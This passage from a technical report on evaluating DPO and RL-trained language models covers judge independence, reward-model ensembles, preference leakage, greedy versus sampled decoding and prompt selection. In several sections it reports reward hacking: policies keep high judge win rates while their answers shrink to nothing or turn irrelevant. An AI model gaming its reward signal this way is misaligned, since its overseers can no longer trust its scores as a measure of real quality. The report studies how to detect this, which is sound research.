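| Skywork | helpfulness | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.925 ± 0.027 | −1.6 ± 4.7 |
| Skywork | UltraFeedback | Gemma-2B | 0.530 ± 0.031 | −9.6 ± 17.1 |
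| GPT-5 | UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.547 ± 0.001 | +0.1 ± 0.1 |

The first row most clearly shows a high score alongside a damaged model. The spread is so small that all three runs must have had win rates of at least 0.96 and lost between about 3.5 and 7 points.

The second row contains the larger fall, but it averages very different runs. A win rate can't exceed 1, so this mean and standard deviation are possible only if one run was near 0.29 and the other two were above 0.9. The accuracy figures fit a similar split, with one run losing about 30 points and the others about 2. If the run with the low win rate was also the one that lost 30 points, the two runs with high win rates lost little accuracy. Gemma-2B's results with DeBERTa on the same prompts show the same pattern.

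A stronger judge did not prevent collapse. On UltraFeedback, five of the six Skywork set-ups lost more than 9 points of accuracy on average, with standard deviations of 15 to 18. In the Gemma-2B row, at least one run must have lost 19 points or more, yet all three runs had win rates between 0.49 and 0.57, so nobody could have identified the failed run from its win rate. Accuracy was much steadier in the GPT-5 runs, but those on UltraFeedback used a larger policy and a learning rate one-fifth as high, so the judge may not be the reason.

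The study scores each policy only with the judge that trained it, so the 0.979 under DeBERTa and the 0.609 under Skywork can't be compared. A fair comparison would need one judge for both policies, preferably one that trained neither.

### What the benchmark check catches and misses

The accuracy figures come from seven standard benchmarks, including ARC (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage). The test software compares the probabilities a model assigns to the listed options. This catches broad damage to the model without relying on a reward model, but the model never has to write an answer.

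A policy could therefore pass the benchmarks and still be useless in conversation. In one run with Gemma-2B and the Beaver judge, the average answer shrank from 206 characters to 97 after 100 steps and 4 after 300. From step 500 onwards, the policy returned empty answers to all 16 test prompts, yet its win rate was above 0.70. Anyone who read the answers would have seen the problem at once. Oh and colleagues don't give this run's benchmark accuracy.

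Conversely, lost accuracy doesn't prove that a policy's answers got worse. The Qwen3-1.7B policy in the first row lost about 5 points on questions about science and everyday reasoning, but it could still have become better at declining harmful requests, which is what the harmlessness prompts are for. Judging that requires reading its answers to those prompts. Oh and colleagues print ten failures from a Llama policy trained with DeBERTa. In one, the policy was asked what naphthalene does and replied that the election wasn't rigged. The examples show that the answers sometimes collapsed, but not how often.

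### Degrees of independence

A second judge can expose errors in the first only where its own errors are different. Its relation to the training judge can take several forms:

1. It is the same model.
2. It is another model trained on the same preference data.
3. It is another model built on the same pretrained base.
4. It shares neither the data nor the base.

A scoring judge often shares both its data and its base model with the training judge, as when a team trains the same reward model twice with different seeds. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much such a judge can miss. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preferences. The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. The researchers then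 used one reward model to pick the best of n answers and scored its picks with the others. It gave these picks the highest scores. Reward models from the same pretraining run scored them lower, and those from other pretraining runs scored them much lower. The gap remained at the largest size, 3 billion parameters.

All of these reward models had learned from the same preference data, so Eisenstein and colleagues also scored their reinforcement-learning policies with two other judges, a larger T5 model trained on that data and a prompted PaLM-2 model that had not seen it. PaLM-2's scores showed more cases in which the win rate fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. They conclude that a judge trained on the same preferences as the reward model can overestimate the gains.

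A reward model's scores also depend on the pretrained model it was built from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same preference data. They then used each model to score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about freedom and achievement higher, while the Gemma-based ones ranked words about love and friendship higher. Training on about 100,000 preference pairs largely removed this difference, but Qwen-based models still differed from both. One-word answers are a narrow test, but two judges built on the same base could share such a bias, and comparing their scores would not reveal it.

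Even judges with different developers make many of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied this in LLM judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

n / ( 1 + (n − 1)ρ )

Five open models, each prompted in two ways, served as ten judges. Their errors had an average correlation (ρ) of 0.206, which makes them equivalent to 10/(1 + 9ρ), or about 3.5, independent judges. If the correlation stayed the same, adding more judges could never raise this number above 1/ρ, or about 4.9.

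Accurate judges shared even more errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right on 91–93% of 400 test pairs, but their error correlation was 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels, which would make accurate judges look wrong on the same pairs. Pairing a leading model with a small open one lowered the correlation to 0.07, but adding small models to a panel doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. The three leading models reached 93.3% accuracy by majority vote, while a mixed panel of eleven reached 91.5%.

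The evidence on model families is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models with the same developer or base architecture. Hossain and colleagues found a similar effect on UltraFeedback but the reverse on RewardBench. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between LLM judges and decision models, a different kind of judge. Choosing a judge from a different company or with a different architecture therefore does not guarantee independent errors.

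The judge can also come from the same model family as the policy. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges from every tested family supported candidates from their own family more than other judges did, although no judge rated its own outputs. Controlling for the text's probability under the judge model reduced this extra support by 61%. A Qwen-based reward model may therefore favour a Qwen policy over a Gemma one. Most of this bias should cancel when comparing a Qwen policy with its own SFT checkpoint.

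### Why combining reward models is only a partial remedy

If reward models make different errors, training against several at once should make each one's errors harder to exploit. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They scored each answer either by the lowest of the five rewards or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-n selection, neither method showed any over-optimisation when measured by a 7-billion-parameter gold model, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With PPO, both methods also needed a small KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation.

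Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference data. On Reddit summaries, best-of-n selection with a single reward model won 85.3% of comparisons with the SFT checkpoint. Using five reward models that shared a pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and using five from separate pretraining runs raised it to 90%. These win rates come from the larger T5 judge trained on the same data, so they may be too high.

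But an ensemble can flag an error only if its members disagree about it. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a summariser for factual accuracy, all the reward models favoured summaries that left out numbers, and so did the ensemble. Coste and colleagues' design could miss such a shared error, because it treated any bias that all five reward models learned from the gold model as correct. In Ono and colleagues' later comparison, the disagreement penalty ranked last.

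### How a judge's errors reach a DPO policy

DPO trains no separate reward model, but something has to label its preference pairs. Suppose a judge with reward r labels them, choosing a over b with probability σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)). The average DPO loss is then lowest when the policy satisfies

β log( π(a|x) / π₀(a|x) ) − β log( π(b|x) / π₀(b|x) ) = r(x,a) − r(x,b)

for every pair. The policy's built-in reward then equals the judge's, apart from a constant for each prompt. Reinforcement learning against r with a KL penalty of strength β has the same ideal solution, so the policy has as much reason to adopt the judge's errors as if it had trained on the reward directly. If the judge always marks its higher-scoring answer as the winner, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and the size of the judge's preference no longer sets a limit.

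The same concern applies to ready-made datasets. GPT-4 produced UltraFeedback's ratings, for example, so it is not an independent judge of a policy trained on them.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *Preference Leakage*. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each labelled preference pairs for a separate copy of Mistral-7B. Both labellers then judged the two trained copies against each other. The leakage score is the percentage by which a copy's win rate from its own labeller exceeds its average win rate across the two judges. After DPO, the score was 5.2%. If a copy's average win rate was 50%, it would get about 52.6% from its own labeller and 47.4% from the other model.

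When the students instead trained directly on text that the two models had written, the score was 23.6%. It fell to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series as the text generators, and to 2.8% when they came from older series in the same family. DPO passes on only a choice between two answers, not the labeller's wording, which may explain its lower score. The DPO figure is a rough estimate because it comes from a single pair of labellers with no spread across seeds.

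### The two-judge test

In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B with several rounds of DPO on labels from PairRM, a reward model that compares two answers at a time. PairRM was also the gold model in their evaluation, so they added GPT-4 as a second judge. The policies answered the AlpacaEval 2.0 prompts with greedy decoding, and both judges compared these answers with GPT-4's. Yang and colleagues call a policy "hacked" if it improves according to PairRM but gets worse according to GPT-4.

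The definition sets no minimum size for either change, and Yang and colleagues' own results show why it needs one. They compared ways of spreading the same number of training prompts over three rounds. With half of the prompts in the first round, a third in the second and a sixth in the last, the policy won 19.41% of comparisons under PairRM and 13.49% under GPT-4. With equal rounds, it won 19.57% and 13.11%. Equal rounds raise the PairRM score and lower the GPT-4 score, so the second policy meets the definition of hacking. On 805 prompts, however, the differences are only about one answer under PairRM and three under GPT-4, and they sensibly don't call this hacking. A safer rule would require the paired interval for each change to exclude zero.

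GPT-4 is also not a fully independent judge, because the policies were first trained on 10,000 examples from UltraFeedback, whose responses were rated by GPT-4. All the policies shared this training, so it matters less when comparing them with each other.

If a policy clearly improves under one judge and clearly gets worse under the other, at least one judge is wrong about which policy people would prefer on those prompts, but the disagreement doesn't show which. The training judge is more likely to be wrong, because training favours answers that it overrates, but the second judge may have its own bias. Both can be right if they measure different things, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Finding out which judge better predicts people's preferences requires human ratings.

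Agreement between two judges is weaker evidence when their errors are correlated. Suppose a new policy is as likely to be better as worse, and each judge picks the better policy 70% of the time. If the judges' errors are independent, their shared verdict is right in 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84%, of the cases where they agree. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both are right is 0.595 and the chance that both are wrong is 0.195, so their shared verdict is right only 75% of the time.

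## Greedy decoding, from the DPO temperature test to repeatability

The score a judge gives a policy also depends on how the policy chooses tokens from its probabilities. A language model computes a number called a logit for every possible next token. At temperature τ, each token's probability is proportional to exp(logit/τ). At τ = 1, the policy samples from the probabilities it learned. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely tokens, and at zero the policy always picks the most likely one, which is called greedy decoding.

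### The DPO temperature test

When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023, they tested how much temperature matters in summarising Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. They started from an SFT checkpoint of GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, and trained it further with either DPO or PPO. Each policy summarised the test posts at temperatures from 0 to 1. They prompted GPT-4 to compare every summary with a human-written one, considering conciseness as well as content.

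At temperature zero, which was also PPO's best temperature, DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO about 57%. At high temperatures, PPO could drop to the level of the base GPT-J model, while DPO's win rate fell much less. Comparing the same weights at temperature 1 would therefore have shown a far wider gap.

They also asked people to compare several policies' summaries with greedy PPO summaries:

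| Summaries compared with greedy PPO | Preferred by people | Preferred by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 58% | 54% |
| SFT checkpoint, temperature 0.25 | 43% | 32% |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 17% | 12% |

The last row compares the PPO policy with itself at a different temperature. People preferred its temperature-1 summaries only 17% of the time, but they preferred those of the SFT checkpoint, sampled at 0.25, 43% of the time. Raising PPO's temperature therefore lowered the preference rate more than removing the preference training did. A researcher who compared PPO at temperature 1 with the checkpoint at 0.25 would probably have concluded that PPO made the model worse.

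The policies also summarised news articles, which they had not trained on. DPO won 36% of comparisons at temperature zero and 31% at 0.25, while PPO won 26% and 23%. DPO's lead shrank from 10 percentage points to 8.

These results come from 2023 models judged by a prompted language model, not a frozen reward model. They show that any score should be reported with its sampling temperature, but they don't show that a temperature of zero is always best.

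### Greedy reward and expected reward

A reward model can measure two different things about a policy. One is the expected reward, the average score of answers sampled from it. For a prompt x it is

V(x) = Σ π(y|x) r(x,y)

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. The other is the greedy reward, r(x,g), where g is the single answer that greedy decoding produces. Reinforcement learning tries to raise V, minus the penalty for drift, and nothing in that objective mentions g.

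The greedy answer may not be the policy's most probable answer. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and the policy has ten equally likely continuations after A but only one after B. Greedy decoding picks A and produces an answer with probability 0.06, although the answer that starts with B has probability 0.4.

Even when every answer is one token long, so that greedy decoding does find the most probable one, the two rewards can move differently. The ideal solution to the penalised objective, which DPO also aims at, is

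π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where π₀ is the SFT checkpoint, β is the strength of the penalty and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Let the checkpoint give a bad answer probability 0.9 and a good one 0.1, with rewards of 0 and 1. At β = 1 the bad answer has weight 0.9 × exp(0) = 0.9 and the good one 0.1 × exp(1) = 0.272. Dividing by their sum, 1.172, gives the good answer a probability of 0.23. The expected reward has more than doubled, from 0.10 to 0.23, but the greedy answer is still the bad one.

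| β | Expected reward | Greedy reward |
|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 0.1 | above 0.99 | 1 |

The greedy answer changes only when the good answer's weight passes the bad one's, which requires

β < Δr / log( π₀(bad) / π₀(good) )

with Δr for the difference in reward. Here that is 1/log 9, or about 0.46. If the checkpoint had been split 60 to 40, any β below about 2.5 would have been enough, and if it had been split 99 to 1, β would have had to fall below 0.22.

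A greedy score can therefore understate or overstate what training did. It misses a gain of 0.35 in expected reward between the checkpoint and β = 0.5, then rises by 1 between β = 0.5 and β = 0.45, where expected reward rose by 0.06. On a list of several hundred prompts these jumps largely average out, because each prompt has its own threshold. The average still measures how many greedy answers changed and how much better the new ones are, so it leaves out improvements that have not yet reached the top of the distribution.

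### How much preference training greedy decoding leaves unused

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, derive the same condition for complete answers and conclude that even the ideal policy inherits the SFT checkpoint's biases. The policy can assign a worse answer a higher probability than a better one because the checkpoint gave the worse answer a much higher probability. The derivation uses the exact reward, so this is not over-optimisation.

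Their remedy is to choose, at each step, the token with the highest ratio of its probability under the DPO policy to its probability under the checkpoint. To avoid nonsense, they consider only tokens to which the DPO policy gives at least a tenth of its top token's probability. In the two-answer example at β = 1, the ratio is 0.23/0.10 = 2.3 for the good answer and 0.77/0.90 = 0.85 for the bad one, so this rule picks the good answer, whereas greedy decoding picks the bad one.

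The experiments come close to this report's procedure. Berdoz and colleagues let SFT checkpoints and DPO policies answer greedily and scored the answers with fixed reward models, which they call oracles. The results for their 3-billion-parameter Llama model were:

| Preference data | Greedy SFT | Greedy DPO | Alignment-aware decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 0.58 | 0.68 | 2.21 |
| Argilla | 1.59 | 2.48 | 5.64 |
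| OpenRLHF mixture | 3.59 | 4.54 | 7.28 |
| HH-RLHF | −1.89 | −1.83 | −0.97 |
| Skywork | 7.93 | 8.45 | 13.71 |
| Nectar | 0.72 | 1.45 | 3.63 |

Each row has its own judge, so scores are comparable only within a row. Greedy DPO outscored greedy SFT in every row and for the three other models tested. But the gain from greedy DPO to alignment-aware decoding was always larger than the gain from greedy SFT to greedy DPO, and about 15 times as large on UltraFeedback. On this evidence, the DPO weights contained much more of the judge's preference than the greedy answers reflected.

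Some of that extra score is probably over-optimisation. For four of the datasets, Berdoz and colleagues trained the oracle themselves and trained the DPO policy on a tenth of the oracle's data. For Skywork and Nectar, the oracles were published reward models that other developers had trained on the same datasets. The oracle and the policy therefore share training preferences, and a decoder that follows those preferences more closely will score well partly through shared mistakes. With the smallest model, trained on Nectar, the oracle rated alignment-aware decoding above greedy DPO on 84% of prompts, while GPT-4 did so on only 44%. With the larger models, GPT-4 usually rated the same method higher as the oracle did, but by a smaller margin on Nectar.

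For the 3-billion-parameter model trained on Skywork data, human raters preferred alignment-aware decoding to greedy DPO 58.7% of the time, compared with a 72% win rate under the reward model. The published ratings imply that the study's 502 human judgements covered all ten pairings of five methods, so only about 50 compared these two, too few to rule out an even split.

The same raters also compared greedy answers with sampled ones. For the sampled method, the DPO policy generated two answers and a small reward model selected one. The oracle scored the selected answers above greedy DPO, at 9.04 against 8.45, but they came last in the human ratings, below even the greedy SFT checkpoint. Reward model scores and human ratings can therefore favour different decoding methods even when the policy's weights are the same.

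### What greedy decoding simplifies

The practical argument for greedy decoding is that each policy writes one answer per prompt, with no sampling randomness. In *Scoring What Matters*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) show how much chance can affect results. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning and compared three checkpoints with the starting model. They sampled answers to 128 prompts from each model at temperature 1, and a language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. After 250 steps, the gain was between 0.32 and 0.35 points, depending on the training seed.

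With independent sampling, 16 answers per prompt were enough to reduce the typical sampling error of a gain to 0.04 points, but 8 were not. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so with one answer per prompt it would have been roughly 0.11 to 0.16 points. The true gain would then have been only two to three times as large as the noise from sampling tokens alone.

A second advantage of greedy decoding is that it ignores changes in a policy's confidence and responds only when a different token comes first. If training multiplies all of a policy's logits by 2, the order of the tokens stays the same and so does the greedy answer. The sampled answers change, because doubling the logits has the same effect as halving the temperature. For example, a token whose logit is 1 above that of the only alternative has a probability of 73% before doubling and 88% after. If that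 token leads to the better answer, expected reward under sampling rises, although the policy ranks its options exactly as before. Halving the original policy's sampling temperature would have given the same improvement without any training.

This matters whenever a training method makes policies more confident. In *Entropy Regularization*, Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) did this deliberately by adding a penalty to supervised fine-tuning that pushes the model to concentrate its next-token probabilities. Greedy accuracy rose from 49.1% to 58.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 52.7% to 57.1% on short programming tasks. A lower effective temperature could by itself raise sampled accuracy, but it would not change greedy outputs, so the penalty must have changed which tokens ranked first. The gains were even larger under sampling, and greater confidence may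 account for some of the difference. These tasks have checkable answers and the training was not preference optimisation, so only the reasoning about decoding applies here.

### What a greedy score cannot show

Zhang and colleagues define a policy by its weights, decoding settings and stopping rule, which includes the length cap. A model decoded greedily and the same model sampled at temperature 1 are therefore two policies. Each has its own expected reward, and even a perfect measurement of the greedy policy's reward would not determine the sampled policy's. If users will receive sampled answers, the greedy score measures a different policy from the one they will use.

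The most serious omission in greedy scoring is rare bad answers. Suppose two policies have the same greedy answer to a prompt, with a reward of 1, but when sampled, the first gives a harmful answer with a reward of −10 in 1% of cases and the second in 10%. Their expected rewards are 0.89 and −0.10, but their greedy scores are equal. Even one sampled answer per prompt would help. If a policy has a 1% chance of a harmful answer on each of 200 prompts, sampling once per prompt has an 87% chance of producing at least one, whereas greedy decoding would produce none.

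Greedy scores also don't measure variety, so a policy that writes the same story every time it is sampled can score the same as one that writes a hundred equally good stories. There is evidence that preference optimisation reduces variety. In *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeatedly sampled answers to each benchmark from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from versions of it trained with DPO and related methods. On several of the benchmarks, scores varied less from run to run after the extra training. The researchers suggest that the sampled answers had become less diverse, although steadier scores could also come from answers that are worded differently but equally good.

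Finally, the greedy path can be unusual. It may fall into a loop, as it did for the reasoning model in *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*. It may also reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. Song and colleagues give a GSM8K problem about a boy who has paid $60 for ten karate classes and wants to know how many he can miss before the cost exceeds $10 per class. Qwen2-7B-Instruct's greedy answer of 4 was correct, but the model reached it by subtracting the $6 price of a class from 10. Of 128 sampled answers to the same question, 89% were wrong. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the greedy reward was 1 and the expected reward about 0.11.

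### Greedy and sampled scores compared

Song and colleagues ran seven chat models on a range of benchmarks, once with greedy decoding and 16 to 128 times with sampling at temperature 1. Greedy decoding usually scored higher. The gap was widest in programming, where Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 58.5% of HumanEval problems with greedy decoding and 31.8% on average with sampling.

Two of the benchmarks with free-form prompts, which are closer to this report's subject, gave opposite results. Both use language models as judges. On Arena-Hard, which has 500 demanding requests that mostly involve code, greedy decoding scored higher for six of the seven models and practically tied with sampling for the seventh. On AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 simpler requests, half of them for information, sampling scored higher for six of the seven. But for five of those six, the advantage was about one standard deviation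 of the scores from separate sampling runs, or less, so a single run could have given the opposite result. Sampling had a clear advantage only for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 29.2% with sampling and 26.8% with greedy decoding.

WildBench, a third set of requests from real users, helps to explain the difference because it breaks down scores by type of task. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 24.1 on coding with greedy decoding and 16.0 with sampling, but on creative tasks it scored 42.2 and 42.4. A smaller Yi model also showed no difference on creative tasks, while Qwen2-7B-Instruct did much better with greedy decoding on both types of task. The effect therefore depends on the mix of prompts and on the model, and a set of prompts asking for letters, toasts and advice is less likely to favour greedy decoding than a set full of coding prompts.

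Decoding can also change whether one model comes out ahead of another. On Arena-Hard, Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 23.7% and 23.5% with greedy decoding, but 16.1% and 18.4% with sampling. The greedy scores differ by about one prompt in 500, which is effectively a tie, so switching to sampling gave Llama a lead rather than reversing the ranking.

For scores from an actual reward model, the best evidence here comes from Dhuliawala, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization*. They added a small network to Llama-3-8B-Instruct that chooses a temperature for each prompt, and left the model's own weights untouched. They then used ArmoRM to compare its answers with those at six fixed temperatures. On UltraFeedback prompts the adaptive version won by these margins:

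| Fixed temperature | Win rate of the adaptive version |
|---|---|
| 0 | 53.1% |
| 0.2 | 53.4% |
| 0.4 | 50.8% |
| 0.6 | 52.2% |
| 0.8 | 52.8% |
| 1.0 | 54.9% |

The fixed temperatures were all tested against the same opponent rather than each other, and their results were similar. Temperature 0.4 came closest to beating the opponent, 1.0 did worst and greedy decoding was in between. With 1,000 prompts, one standard error would be about 1.6 points, so most of these differences could be chance. For this model and this judge, temperature hardly mattered on general instructions. It mattered much more for the PPO policy of 2023, whose sampled answers lost to its greedy answers by 83% to 17%.

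On a mixed test, the network learned to choose low temperatures for mathematics, high ones for short stories and mostly middling ones for UltraFeedback. The preferences for the stories came from ArmoRM, so the network learned this reward model's preferences, which may differ from people's. In another test, every sentence of a story had to begin with "Ab". Greedy decoding followed the rule well but produced duller stories, while stories sampled at high temperatures broke the rule. The adaptive network used an average temperature of 0.21 for the first token of a sentence and 0.55 for the rest, so a single global temperature is a compromise even within one answer.

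Greedy decoding is therefore a reasonable default for comparing a policy with its SFT checkpoint, but a poor basis for claims about creative range or about behaviour at other temperatures.

### Why temperature zero can still give different text

Two runs of greedy decoding with the same model and prompt can produce different answers because of how computers round numbers, even though the output is in principle a fixed function of the weights and the prompt.

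Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. It can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. If a program adds 256 + 1 + 1 from left to right, the first sum rounds back to 256, and so does the second. If it adds the two ones first, the result is 258. So the order of addition can change the result, and a language model performs a vast number of additions for every token.

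The order of the additions can change for reasons unrelated to the prompt. Inference software processes prompts in batches, and graphics processors split long sums into pieces to work on them in parallel. Many programs choose the split based on batch size, so a prompt can get slightly different logits in a batch of 8 than in a batch of 64. The logits can also change with the type or number of processors. On a shared server, the batch depends on other users' requests. When the hardware, software and batches are identical, results usually repeat exactly.

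A tiny change in the logits usually doesn't change which token greedy decoding picks, because the top token leads by a wide margin. It matters when two tokens are nearly tied. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so logits of 20.00 and 20.05 both become 20.00, and the software has to break the tie by some arbitrary rule. A rounding error elsewhere in the network could also put either token ahead.

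Each token depends on all the tokens before it, so after two runs first differ, for example when one answer opens with "Here are" and the other with "There are", the answers can diverge in length, structure and quality. Long answers are more likely to differ because they contain more near-ties. If one token in 5,000 flips between two set-ups, about 10% of 500-token answers will differ, compared with 63% of 5,000-token answers.

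There are three main ways to deal with this:

1. Keep the model, software version, processors, batch size and order of prompts the same for every policy, and save the answers. This is cheap, but it only makes the run repeatable on the same system.
2. Use software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The answer then no longer depends on which other prompts share the batch, usually at some cost in speed.
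3. Calculate in 32-bit precision, which reduces each rounding error by a factor of about 65,000. Near-ties flip far less often, but the calculation needs more time and memory. Storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them just before each calculation saves part of the memory.

One can check whether any of this is necessary by decoding the SFT checkpoint twice with different batch sizes, scoring both sets of answers with the frozen judge, and comparing them as if they came from two policies. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is numerical noise. If 20 of 200 answers differ, and the score differences among those 20 have a standard deviation of 1, the mean over all prompts will typically be off by √20/200, or about 0.02. In the earlier example with 200 prompts, the standard error of the paired difference was 0.089, so noise of this size would hardly matter for a gain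 of 0.5. It would matter for a claimed gain of 0.03, or for a claim that two runs agree exactly.

The judge performs the same kind of arithmetic, so its scores can also shift slightly from run to run. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by storing the first score for each prompt and answer and reusing it whenever the same pair recurred. Storing scores also helps with greedy comparisons, because two policies that write identical answers to a prompt then get exactly the same score.

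### What remains uncertain

Greedy decoding removes only one source of variation completely:

| Source of variation | Effect of greedy decoding | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | removes it | sample several answers to each prompt |
| Choice of prompts | leaves it | standard error of the paired differences |
| Training seed | leaves it | train each method several times |
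| Numerical settings | leaves it | decode the same policy again in another set-up |

Greedy decoding may even increase the variation between prompts. In the two-answer example, expected reward rises modestly on any prompt with those probabilities, while the greedy reward changes by 0 or 1 depending on whether the prompt has crossed its threshold. If some prompts have crossed their thresholds and others haven't, the greedy differences will be widely scattered. The paired standard error accounts for this scatter, so greedy decoding doesn't always give a narrower interval than sampling.

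The training seed controls the order of the training examples, among other things. Dhanakshirur and colleagues repeated each of their GSM8K and programming experiments with five seeds and evaluated the models with greedy decoding. Accuracy varied across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points. If two methods each have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so a two-point lead would be unremarkable even if the methods were equally good. The 9-point gain on GSM8K is well beyond this variation. Online DPO can vary far more, as the collapsed runs in Oh and colleagues' experiments showed.

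Showing that DPO with these settings raises the score requires training several policies from different seeds and reporting how much their mean differences from the checkpoint vary. With a single training run, a narrow paired interval supports only the claim that this DPO policy scores higher than this checkpoint, however many prompts are used.

### When to add sampled answers

Several sampled answers per prompt are worth scoring when users will receive sampled answers, when a rare failure would be serious, or when the policy should give varied answers. They also help when many greedy answers are loops, or when most are identical to the checkpoint's, since the policy may have improved but too little to change many greedy answers. If a method makes the policy more confident, both greedy and sampled scores are needed, because a lower temperature might have achieved the same thing if only the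 sampled score rises.

The temperature and other sampling settings should match the intended use and be the same for all policies. The analyst first averages each policy's scores for each prompt, then takes the paired differences between policies. Answers to the same prompt share its difficulty, so eight answers to each of 200 prompts are not 1,600 independent observations.

The benefit of extra samples soon levels off. Let B be the variance between prompts of the true difference in expected reward, and W the variance that random token choices add when each policy writes one answer. With n prompts and k answers per prompt from each policy, the standard error of the mean difference is

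√( (B + W/k) / n )

With B = 1, W = 2 and n = 200, the standard error is 0.122 with one answer per prompt, 0.087 with four and 0.075 with sixteen, and no number of answers can reduce it below 0.071. One answer to each of 400 prompts also gives 0.087, but takes 400 answers in total instead of 800. Adding prompts is therefore more efficient than adding answers per prompt when the only aim is a precise average. Detecting rare failures on a particular prompt, or measuring the variety of its answers, requires sampling that prompt repeatedly.

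Sharing randomness between the two policies can also make sampling less noisy. In the method that Zhang and colleagues call Independent Star, the starting policy first writes an answer y. The trained policy keeps this answer with probability min(1, π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)). Otherwise it draws a new one from the answers that training made more probable, in proportion to how much probability each gained. Each policy's answers, taken alone, still follow its own distribution exactly, but the two policies give the same answer as often as possible.

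In the two-answer example at β = 1, independent draws would make the difference in reward 1, 0 or −1, with a variance of 0.27. With the shared draw, the trained policy switches from the bad answer to the good one 13% of the time and otherwise gives the same answer as the starting model. The average difference is still 0.13, but the variance falls to 0.11, so the same precision takes fewer than half as many samples. In the Qwen experiment, this method reached a sampling error of 0.04 with 8 answers per prompt instead of 16. Identical answers add nothing to the difference and don't need scoring, which helped reduce the total resources used for generating and judging by 46% to 51%. The method requires the probability of every complete answer under both models, so it works for checkpoints on a researcher's own machine but not for models behind an interface that returns only text.

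## Choosing the prompts

Adding prompts makes the average score more precise, but the average still describes only the kinds of request on the list. If a policy has got better at writing letters and worse at writing code, its average will rise or fall depending on the mix of the two. Researchers therefore need to decide whose requests the list should represent, and to check that neither the policies nor the reward model used for scoring was trained on the prompts.

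### Where free-form prompts come from

| Prompt set | Size | Origin | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, held-out part | one or two thousand prompts, out of more than 60,000 | older public collections of instructions | many policies and judges trained on the rest |
| Anthropic HH-RLHF, test split | about 8,500 comparisons | crowdworkers' conversations with Anthropic's early models | paid testers instead of ordinary users; dates from 2022 |
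| AlpacaEval | 805 prompts | five public test sets | mostly short, simple requests |
| Arena-Hard v2.0, hard part | 500 prompts | real user requests | only code and mathematics |
| Arena-Hard v2.0, creative part | 250 prompts | requests to Chatbot Arena, since renamed LMArena | only creative writing |
| MT-Bench | 80 questions, each with a follow-up | researchers wrote them for the benchmark | very small; half of its eight categories have right answers |
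| Logged prompts | up to millions | users of a running service | duplicates, greetings and private details |

The easiest prompts to obtain are those in a held-out part of the preference data. They resemble the training prompts, so a gain on them shows that the training carries over to new requests of the same kind but gives little evidence about other kinds.

AlpacaEval's prompts were meant to imitate real use. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, had logs from a public demonstration of the Alpaca model but could not release them for privacy reasons. They instead combined 252 prompts from the Self-Instruct test set, 188 from Open Assistant, 156 from Koala, 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness test data and 80 from Vicuna. Model rankings on this mixture correlated highly with rankings on the private requests. Typical prompts ask what caused the Great Depression or which toys encourage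 imaginative play. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) describes the Vicuna prompts as relatively easy and the Koala prompts as genuine user queries. The largest part, from *Self-Instruct* (2022), reflects researchers' ideas of what users want, since researchers wrote at least some of its 252 instructions themselves.

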